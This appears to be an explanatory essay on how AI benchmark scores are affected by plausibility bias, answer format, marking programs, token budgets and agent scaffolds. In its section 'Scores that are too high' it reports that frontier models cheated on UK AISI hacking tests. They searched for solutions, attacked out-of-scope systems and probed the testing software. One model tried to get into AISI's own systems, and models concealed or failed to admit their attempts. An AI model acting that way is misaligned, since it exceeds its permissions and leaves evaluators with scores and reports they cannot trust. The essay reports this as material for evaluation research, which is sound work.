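Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning*, looked for similar effects in language models. One of their tasks was to judge whether a conclusion follows from its premises. Take this argument:

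All mammals can fly. Whales are mammals. Therefore, whales can fly.

The conclusion is absurd, but it does follow. Now compare:

All cats are animals. Some animals are pets. Therefore, some cats are pets.

The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises would still hold if every pet were a dog. People often reject valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions and accept invalid arguments with believable ones. The models showed a similar bias, and did better on Wason's card puzzle when the rule was realistic.

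One might expect this from a system trained to predict text, since people write down far more believable conclusions than absurd ones. A logic test that uses only everyday examples can overestimate a model, because the model can often reach the right answer by favouring what is plausible. If the test uses only absurd examples, it can underestimate the model. To separate logic from plausibility, a tester needs valid and invalid arguments, some of each with believable conclusions and some with unbelievable ones.

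These models are several generations old. GPT-5.4's success with scrambled alphabets doesn't show whether the bias towards believable conclusions has gone, because a model's knowledge of the world doesn't conflict with the logic of an argument in those problems.

### New numbers in old problems

The story is simpler to change in arithmetic word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. A model that can solve the original question should be able to solve the new versions, because they need the same steps.

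Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did, and scores also varied from one set of versions to another. Google's Gemma2-9B, for instance, scored over 12 points higher on its best set than on its worst. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the original questions might have leaked into the models' training data. They also proposed, more generally, that the models were matching problems to solution steps seen in training rather than reasoning formally.

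Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the open models. A model that gets one version of a question wrong will probably get the others wrong too, so 50 versions of one question are not 50 independent pieces of evidence. When the researchers allowed for this, only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change in accuracy.

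They also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not grow significantly. Adjusting for the size of the numbers made the change statistically insignificant in four of the eight remaining models. With Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the drop also disappeared when the model wrote a program to do the calculation, so it apparently had trouble with the arithmetic, not with working out what to calculate.

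The re-test greatly weakens the claim that changing the numbers shows a general inability to reason. Even in the original study, GPT-4o's accuracy hardly fell. A statistically insignificant drop may still be real, however, because 100 original questions are too few to detect small effects.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) repeated the comparison with three open models. Their accuracy fell by an average of 4.3 points on the new versions when they had to answer immediately, and by only 1.4 points when they could write out their steps. A drop of that size matters little for most purposes, though it still makes sense for testers to use fresh numbers in case the originals have leaked.

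### Facts that don't matter

Irrelevant facts cause more trouble than new numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues added remarks to their problems that sound as if they matter but leave the answer unchanged. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average." He has

44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis.

OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Accuracy fell for every model tested, by as much as 65 points for the small model Phi-3-mini. Worked examples that ignored such remarks did not reliably help the models.

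The kiwi problem is not a perfectly fair test of arithmetic. Numbers in school problems are usually there for a reason, and the word "but" suggests that the small kiwis should be treated differently. A pupil trying to guess what the teacher wants might subtract them, like the children who thought that an adult repeating a question must want a new answer. A clearer question could show whether a model has misread the purpose of the remark about size or can't set it aside.

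*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) found that irrelevant facts still caused trouble for models. The test used 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, typically 226 words long. Akimitsu wrote a second version of each by adding a passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but didn't affect the solution. Thirty-eight models answered every version five times, with and without a request for an explanation.

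Adding an irrelevant passage lowered average accuracy by about 12 points, from 58.7% to 46.4%. All but one of the models did worse, and the most affected lost 27 points. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points, but the passage still lowered it by just as much. The mistakes were hard to spot because the models' final answers still usually followed from the reasoning they gave.

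Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection, since the loss was similar across types of model:

| Type of model | Without the passage | With the passage | Loss in points | Share of correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

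On the measure in the last column, though, reasoning does seem to offer some protection. Models that reason by default lost about a sixth of the answers they would otherwise have got right, while those with no reasoning mode lost nearly a third. But only five models had no reasoning mode, and the models differed in many other ways.

All the models ran at their default settings, so the experiment doesn't show how they would do with more reasoning effort or a warning that some of the facts were irrelevant. Akimitsu keeps the problems private so that they don't end up in training data. This is sensible, but other researchers have to request the problems before they can check that the added passages are irrelevant.

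Such passages, like the percentages in the mammogram problem, are an auxiliary demand in some tests but not in others. Picking out the relevant facts is often a large part of an economist's job.

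## The form of the answer and how it is marked

A model can solve a problem and get no marks because the marking program can't read its response. It can also get full marks for picking an answer it could not have produced by itself. Testers make choices at every step between the response and the mark, and some well-known claims about what models can't do have depended on those choices.

### Choosing an answer or producing one

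Multiple-choice questions are popular because a program only has to check a letter. If a model can answer freely, it may word the correct answer in many ways, and someone has to decide which count. But listing the options changes the task. A person who can't remember when the Thirty Years' War ended may still pick 1648 from a list that also has 1066, 1914 and 1969.

A model can even pick the correct option from the options alone, without seeing the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to do this and tested it on questions it had not trained on.

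| Benchmark | Random guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA, second version | 50% | 83% |

MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of four, which should make guessing harder. But GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong answers, and they seem to differ from the correct ones in ways that a model can learn. TruthfulQA originally had four options per question, and a model could do well by choosing the odd one out. A later version has two options to prevent this, but Qwen3-4B still scored 83% on it.

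Other models don't necessarily get two-fifths of their MMLU-Pro marks from such clues. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to find them, and without that training it scored 23% from the options alone. They acknowledge that a model that can see the question may not use the clues at all.

They recommend hiding the options, letting the model answer freely, and having a second language model compare the response with the stored answer. They tested this on hard mathematics problems, for which a program can reliably check free answers. They measured how well each way of marking agreed with that program, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, and 85% of its errors were in the model's favour. Comparison with the stored answer scored 0.97, even when a very small model did the comparing.

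Having the stored answer raised agreement from 0.72 to 0.98 when DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, judged the responses. This makes sense, since it is usually easier to see that two answers match than to solve the problem. But if a task has a huge number of correct answers, such as "draw a network that contains a loop", it is easier to look for the loop than to compare the drawing with one stored example.

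In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions into true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions about the same facts. They wrote three versions of each question in each form, and counted a form as solved if the model got at least two right. GLM4-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, solved 77% of the items in at least one form but only 12% in all four. It solved 48% as multiple choice and 27% as open questions.

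The gap between 77% and 12% exaggerates the inconsistency. A model could get about half of the true-or-false questions right by guessing, which inflates the first figure. Human checkers also found that about 8% of the rewritten questions they examined had not kept the original answer. A larger model from the same family did better, solving 90% of the questions in at least one form and 26% in all four.

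The researchers then gave GLM4-9B extra training on multiple-choice questions alone. Its multiple-choice accuracy rose from 48% to 53%, but its accuracy on open questions stayed at 27%. This is good evidence that the two kinds of question measure partly different things, and that a developer can improve one score without improving the other. People rarely give a chatbot four possible answers to choose from, so open questions are usually the better guide to how useful a model will be to them.

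### Braces and code fences

Many testers also tell the model how to lay out its answer. Mehta (2026), in *Format Sensitivity Index*, compared five sets of these instructions, or "wrappers", on seven question-answering benchmarks. The wrappers included instructions to give the answer alone, to use JSON (a standard format for exchanging data between programs), and to put the answer between start and end markers. Mehta collected 140,000 responses from four models.

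The index in the title is the spread between best and worst accuracy, the same measure Sclar and colleagues used for prompt layouts. The table gives its average over the seven tasks, along with the spread in the share of responses from which the marking program could extract an answer.

| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 points | 96.9 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 points | 74.3 points |
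| Mistral-7B | 22.1 points | 28.4 points |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 points | 0.3 points |

The most extreme case was Phi-4, a Microsoft model, which scored over 75% with the markers and 0.7% with JSON. It began 85.3% of its JSON responses with a code fence, a row of symbols that labels the text as code. The program could read only 2.8% of the responses and marked the rest wrong.

The lower score is much worse than random, although Mehta describes it as near random. Some of the questions have yes-or-no answers, and guessing would get about half of those right. A score far below chance strongly suggests a problem with the marking, so testers should look at the raw responses before drawing conclusions about the model.

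The instructions forbade code fences, so Phi-4 did make a mistake, and software that expects plain JSON would also fail on those responses. The 0.7% score is a fair measure of how well Phi-4 would work inside such software, but it greatly understates what the model knows about science.

All four models are fairly old, and Mehta did not test the settings that some providers now use to force a model to produce valid JSON. The experiment also stopped every response after 24 tokens, even when the wrapper asked the model to reason first. It therefore shows how badly a layout rule can distort a score, but not how often this happens with current models and sensible settings.

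### A deficit that disappeared

Marking problems can also produce a false result that looks convincing because it recurs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained models to reason in Greek, which has far less training text than English. All 12 trained versions they compared scored three percentage points lower on common-sense questions than the original model. They concluded that the training had made the models forget something.

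When the researchers asked 300 of the questions again and requested only a letter, the trained models came out 1.7 points ahead. That lead is about five questions, too small to show that training helped. But a real loss of common sense should have appeared with short answers too, so they withdrew the claim that training had caused one.

Requiring a letter-only answer helped in one subject but not on logic problems with three possible answers. On those, the original model scored 29.6%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing, apparently because the problems required written reasoning.

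Kirouane and Petrocheilos also found that their marking program took the last option mentioned anywhere in a response as the answer, even though the prompt had asked for a separate answer line. If a model gave the right answer and then explained why another option was wrong, the program could record the wrong option as its answer. In one test, this gave a trained model a false advantage of 29.8 points over the original, which wrote longer responses.

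The other fault was that the program misread numbers written in the Greek format. Greek writers use a full stop to separate thousands and a comma for decimals, the reverse of the English convention, so the program read 114.200 (114,200 in English notation) as 114.2 and marked it wrong. This affected only five of 1,100 answers, but a developer who tested the program on English answers alone would not have noticed it.

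### Safety scores with and without options

Marking can matter even more when a score is meant to show that a model is safe. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six leading models from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on four sets of questions. These checked whether the models relied on social stereotypes, repeated common misconceptions, agreed with users to please them (sycophancy), and refused harmful requests without refusing harmless ones.

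Gringras asked each model the questions directly and through three scaffolds. The first let the model reason in a loop with simple tools, and the second had another copy of the model criticise the answer. The third, called map-reduce, split the question into parts, sent the parts to the model in separate calls, and combined the results in a final call. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 responses.

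Overall, 75.9% of the direct responses counted as safe, as did about 75% of those from the first two scaffolds. With map-reduce, the figure fell to 68.6%. This drop alone does not show that splitting up the work makes models behave less safely.

Most of the questions were multiple choice, and the map-reduce scaffold usually lost the answer options when it split the questions into parts. Gringras logged the calls and found option markers in 75 of the 150 original questions, but in only eight of the 423 inputs to the calls that worked on the parts. Those calls were in effect answering open-ended questions, and the final call had to turn their answers into a choice.

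Gringras then restored the options on 200 questions about stereotypes and misconceptions. Opus 4.6 gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 through map-reduce, and 186 through map-reduce with the options restored. Three other models recovered between 40% and 66% of their losses, and Llama 4 recovered none. The missing options therefore probably explain much of the drop for most of the models, although the new prompts also included an instruction to consider the options, which may have helped by itself.

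In another experiment, five models answered 220 questions both with and without answer options. The table also includes two sets of questions that don't test safety.

| Questions | Multiple choice | Free response | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Stereotypes (BBQ) | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 points |
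| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 point |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Without answer options, the models looked safer but less knowledgeable, possibly because a list helps a model recognise a fact but also shows it the flattering answer or the popular misconception. The size of the difference varied by model. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 did better than Opus 4.6 with options (57% to 42%) but worse without them (60% to 75%), so a company's choice between them could depend on the format.

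Gringras points out that these differences don't come from the form of the answer alone. A program marked the multiple-choice answers, while a language model judged the free-form ones, perhaps more generously. The samples were also small, with 30 questions on misconceptions and ten on facts about AI. Three of the 50 general-knowledge questions referred to options that were no longer there. Without those three questions, the drop on direct calls shrank from 8.8 points to 6.0.

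The choice of marker made a large difference elsewhere in the study. An earlier version of the paper used a program that looked for typical refusal phrases to decide whether a model had refused a request. Such a program can mistake an agent's long reasoning for partial compliance. When Gringras replaced it with a language model as judge, the two agreed only modestly better than chance would predict, and four of the five exploratory findings changed:

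- A drop of 28.6 points in one measure of agreement vanished.
- An apparent fall of 14.2 points in how firmly DeepSeek handled borderline requests became a rise of 3.6.
- The rate at which intermediate calls leaked information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%.
- A distinction between three types of safety behaviour became less clear-cut.

Only the finding that map-reduce reduced unnecessary refusals survived more or less intact, at 13.7 points instead of 15.3.

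The judge may have made mistakes. A second language model agreed with it on about 95% of a large sample, but two models can make the same mistakes, and no people independently re-marked the responses. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, also helped build the testing software. When Gringras left that model out, the drop with map-reduce was 5.6 points instead of 7.3, so the main result doesn't depend on including it.

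Even a well-meant instruction can lower a safety score. In another experiment, Gringras told the models to check their answers aggressively for bias, and all six scored lower on the stereotype questions, by 2 to 22 points. They more often replied that the answer was unknown, even when the passage contained it.

Gringras wants developers to report every safety benchmark with and without answer options. This would take little extra work and would show which scores depend heavily on the form. If they report only one, it should be the form closest to how people will use the model.

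### The Illusion of Thinking

The best-known dispute about how models have to answer began in June 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025). The paper tested models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on four puzzles that get harder with more pieces.

One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The models had to list every move, and a program checked the list.

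The models did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that size they also started to write less reasoning, although most were far below the 64,000-token limit. Giving them a method for solving the puzzle didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving skills and might face "fundamental barriers" to reasoning.

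*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, argued that the experiment had measured something else. It estimated that each move took about ten tokens to write down. The table shows what this implies. The last column illustrates how small errors add up, assuming that a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake.

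| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the list | Chance of a perfect list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | 0.03% |

With 13 disks, the list no longer fits within 64,000 tokens, so no model could have passed. But most of the models failed before nine disks, when the list still fit easily. An earlier version of Lawsen's reply put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed the models rewrote the list at each step. Readers pointed out that the models didn't do this, and Lawsen corrected the calculation and conceded that the collapse came well before the limit.

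Lawsen then suggested that the models were choosing to stop early. In a replication posted on Twitter, one model wrote that the pattern continued and that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This probably explains some failures, but not all. Shojaee and colleagues screened the responses for the requested format and reported that Claude's first error with 10 disks often came around move 100. With 12 disks, Claude went wrong before move 50, which a small, constant error rate wouldn't explain either.

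The strongest criticism concerned another puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Lawsen pointed out that with six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle has no solution. The researchers had included these impossible versions and marked every answer to them wrong. Those results should not count against the models, but Claude also failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves. Neither the length limit nor the impossible versions explain that failure. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen few examples of this puzzle in training.

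Lawsen also asked several models to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen ran only a few trials, and the program is a standard exercise that the models could have memorized. Still, a model that writes a correct program has given a complete solution, so a slip in a list of thousands of moves is weak evidence that it can't solve the puzzle.

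Shojaee and colleagues made a reasonable point that the models they tested couldn't reliably carry out a method over hundreds of steps, even when the prompt supplied it. That matters if a model has to work without a program to help it, but it is a narrower weakness than the paper's title suggests. For the Tower of Hanoi, the results are better evidence of unreliable execution than of an inability to reason. They also come from early-2025 models, so they don't show what later models can do.

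### Scores that are too high

Models can also get marks they don't deserve by breaking the rules of a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this in its cybersecurity tests, in which a model must find a hidden string of characters inside a simulated computer system. The marking program checks whether the string is correct, but not how the model got it.

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal by a shortcut that the rules forbid or that lies outside the task. The term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Common examples were searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems outside the exercise, and probing the testing software for the answer.

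All five models AISI tested tried to cheat in some runs, though nobody had prompted them to. Each model had 475 runs, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, or about 67 runs. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often.

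These rates count attempts, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. Some attempts fail, and a model that cheats might have solved the task honestly anyway. The rates may also be too low, because AISI found the attempts with an automated monitor that can miss some. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) searched its old transcripts and found several examples of successful cheating on coding and cybersecurity benchmarks.

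Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's tests, models did not always admit to an attempt, and less than half of the time did they describe what they had done as wrong. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the forbidden action either. AISI therefore has people read the transcripts before it publishes a capability result. It says that, to the best of its knowledge, no undetected cheating has raised its published scores. Cheating did significantly affect an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, another independent evaluator.

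In one of AISI's tests, a mistake in the set-up made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Any pass would have been false, but a successful break-in would also have shown real hacking ability, which the test was meant to measure.

Testers can't deal with cheating just by changing a pass to a fail, because the model might have solved the task without cheating if the shortcut had not been there. A fail would then underestimate its ability. It is better to close the shortcut, run the test again, and report separately how the model got around the rules.

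## Computing budget, tools and scaffolds

A test can also stop before the model has finished. Qwen3-8B needed up to about a thousand tokens for a school word problem, but an agent that searches files, runs commands and recovers from its mistakes may need tens of millions. Testers pay for those tokens, so they set a cap. They also choose the scaffold, which affects how much the agent can do before it reaches the cap.

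### One long attempt or several short ones

An agent rereads the record of its work so far at each step. Testers often count what the model reads as well as what it writes, so a long record can use up the budget quickly, even if the final answer is a single line.

Suppose a tester has 10 million tokens to spend on one task. The agent could make one long attempt, with room to explore, notice a mistake and change its plan. Or it could make ten fresh attempts of a million tokens each, and the tester would count the task as solved if any of them succeeded. The better choice depends on the task:

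- If the task takes at least two million tokens of work, every short attempt will run out, and only the long one can succeed.
- If the task takes 200,000 tokens but depends on an idea that the model has in one attempt out of five, ten short attempts have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89% chance of at least one success. A single long attempt may do worse if the model gets stuck on a bad idea.

A token cap tends to cut off the longest tasks first. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (July 2026) identifies the fewest tokens that any agent needed to solve each of 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises. The number rose with the time a skilled person would take. AISI roughly estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. One of AISI's tests is a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human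 expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

This pattern has large exceptions. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved the six longest hacking exercises in every attempt with at most 2.5 million tokens, although each would take an expert eight hours or more. Human working time is therefore only a rough guide to the budget a task needs.

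Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why an agent's cost per task may rise: the agent may be doing longer tasks, for which a person would also charge more, or it may be spending more relative to what a person would cost for the same task. Only the second looks like an unfair way to raise the score. Giving an agent the same cap for every task ignores differences in task length, like giving a person ten minutes for every job, whether it is a short letter or a tax return.

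### Raising the cap to 50 million tokens

Until late 2025, testers had little reason to pay for very large budgets, because most models soon got stuck and extra tokens only added to the cost. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026 with the security company Irregular, found that newer models could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. Older models also gained, but less. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (rounds of the agent's loop).

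The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. A tester who stopped at 10 million would have reported that the models couldn't solve them.

The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If B is the budget in tokens, and a and b are constants fitted to the results, then

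success rate = a + b × log₂(B).

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds an average of about 5.4 percentage points. At that rate, the next 5.4 points would require another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. The rate can't hold indefinitely, because no success rate can exceed 100%.

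A single attempt was still cheap. With AISI's 50-million-token limit, runs cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged under $1 for easier tasks but cost almost $100 for a few of the hardest. Testing a model costs much more in total because it requires many tasks and several attempts at each. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost $3,550 for one model.

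The March study covered only hacking tasks and included too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely. In separate tests on simulated networks, AISI found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. Raising the budget took no technical skill from the operator, so an unskilled attacker with enough money could do the same.

### Time horizons

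Testers often summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which they predict that the agent will succeed with a given probability. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times people on most of its tasks, has the agent try each task six times, and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. If t is the human time, the curve can take this form:

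P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, because a task with t = h has a success probability of 1/2, and β describes how quickly that probability falls as tasks get longer. Setting the probability to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, t = h × 0.25^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually much faster than people on the tasks they complete. Horizon estimates are also imprecise. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

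For hacking, AISI uses the 80% horizon and normally caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens. The low cap keeps results comparable over the years, but AISI says the results understate what the models can do. With this cap, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the horizon of the leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

In the July study, AISI recalculated the horizons with larger budgets. Raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised the estimate for the leading models from about 2 hours to about 14. Among models released in the past year, the trend was also about 60% steeper with the higher cap, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens. For example, a horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year. If the trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double every two and a half months and grow 28-fold in a year.

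The direction of this change is better established than the 14-hour figure. In May, the longest task in AISI's set would have taken an expert 12 hours, and only six would have taken eight hours or more. AISI said then that without the cap, the leading models succeeded too often for it to calculate a horizon. The July estimate relied on a modified curve fit, and unless AISI had added longer tasks by then, 14 hours is longer than any task in the test. The two-hour figure is also hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the six longest tasks under the same cap. Perhaps those tasks are unusually easy for models, or the models fail at some much shorter ones.

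### The cheapest budget per success

Irregular proposed a measure called cost per success, which can help testers choose a cap. It is the total cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number of successes.

A hypothetical agent makes one attempt at each of ten hard tasks, at a price of $1 per million tokens. Each attempt ends when the agent succeeds or reaches a token cap. With a high enough cap, the agent would solve four of the tasks after 8, 12, 15 and 18 million tokens, and a fifth after 45 million. It would never solve the other five.

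| Cap in tokens | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0 | $50 | no successes |
| 10 million | 1 | $98 | $98 |
| 20 million | 4 | $173 | $43 |
| 50 million | 5 | $348 | $70 |

The cost per success is lowest at an intermediate cap, because a low cap ends attempts too early and a very high one lets agents continue long after a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular found the same pattern in their own results on difficult tasks.

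AISI suggests using the dip to avoid overspending. This works well for estimating what a sensible attacker would pay, but not for finding everything a model can do. In the example, a tester who chose the cheapest cap, 20 million tokens, would never learn that the agent could solve the fifth task. To find the limit of a dangerous skill, testers should keep raising the budget past the dip until the agent stops solving new tasks. AISI is working on a rule of this kind, which it calls a "minimum informative budget".

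### Where more tokens help less

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's July study, gives several reasons not to expect the same gains everywhere. It tests six Anthropic and OpenAI models, from Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with more tokens than published tests typically allow. It also calculates how the models would score if testers split the larger budget equally among ten fresh attempts and counted a task as solved if any one succeeded.

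| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | One long attempt | Ten short attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
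| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 50.1% | 78.4% |

The small gains on the two software benchmarks and the rise of about 25% that AISI's July summary reports for them can both be true if scores climb steeply at first and then level off as the budget grows. The summary compares budgets of 1 million and 10 million tokens, while the table starts from the top of the range that published tests already use. The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models.

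The plateau is clearest on HealthBench, where the models hardly improved with over 600 times the usual budget. They had no tools in this test, so they couldn't look up a fact or check a diagnosis. McFadyen and colleagues also think the scaffold may have been unsuitable, or the grader, the older model GPT-4o-mini, may have been unable to recognise better answers.

Extra tokens help more when the agent can find out that it has gone wrong. In half the runs, the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct and let it try again. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised success by 25.2 points with this feedback and by 9.3 points without it. The feedback made a smaller difference on SWE-Bench Pro and no statistically clear difference on the other three benchmarks. Programming and hacking tasks already provide some feedback, since code either runs or produces an error.

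METR found less benefit from very large budgets on its own software tasks. It gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens per attempt but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. When METR (2026) raised Claude Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed. Both models date from November 2025, and AISI found that newer models benefit more from larger budgets, so these results may not hold for today's models. They still show that a finding about hacking doesn't automatically apply to other software work.

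AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set, even though their average scores rose. Testers therefore can't assume that a new model still has every ability they found in the old one.

Readers often lack the information to judge whether a budget was large enough. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit.

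### Changing the scaffold

The effect of a budget depends on the scaffold. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so an agent can't use 50 million tokens unless its scaffold shortens or summarises the record of its earlier work. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Lewis, who gave a model little room for this record and changed only how the scaffold managed it. The model then solved 72 of 169 software problems, up from 43.

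A recent test of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games, shows how misleading the budget effect can be if testers use only one scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for a standard set-up and for one that, according to R&D World, used OpenAI's own software for managing the record.

| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | With OpenAI's software |
|---|---|---|
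| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the other software, Astra's effort setting hardly mattered in these games, and the runs were cheaper. Someone who saw only the standard results would conclude instead that Astra needs a lot of reasoning to play them.

To isolate the effect of a scaffold, testers have to keep the model, tasks and tools the same. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, came close to this with five models and 139 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. Each model had three attempts at each question with each of three scaffolds:

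- In the simple loop, the model alternates between acting and reading the result.
- In the team scaffold, the same model takes the roles of a planner, an actor and a rater who reviews the work.
- In the plan-first scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without tools and then carries it out.

Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest difference of any single model, at 28 percentage points. On the harder questions, it scored 84% with the team scaffold and 56% with the simple loop. These scores leave out runs affected by a software fault that occurred when the agent fetched web pages. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. Some of them may have been on difficult questions, so leaving them out could inflate the team scaffold's score. The simple loop also had different tools, including a web browser instead of a search tool, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the loop itself.

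The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so they can be compared more cleanly. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.2% with the team scaffold and 86.0% with the plan-first one. On the easier questions, GPT-5.5 scored nearly the same with each, 84.3% and 84.9% respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest Claude model in the study, did poorly with the plan-first scaffold, scoring 22.6% on the easier questions, about 23 points below its best result. Starace had turned off the models' reasoning modes, and the differences might be smaller for models that can already plan before they act.

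Elaborate scaffolds don't always improve results. METR compared its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, the coding products that Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. It found no statistically significant difference in time horizon for Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max apparently did much worse in Codex, with a horizon of under an hour compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's scaffold, though the tasks were not exactly the same. METR suspects that Codex suits a different way of working, and many people do use such products interactively.

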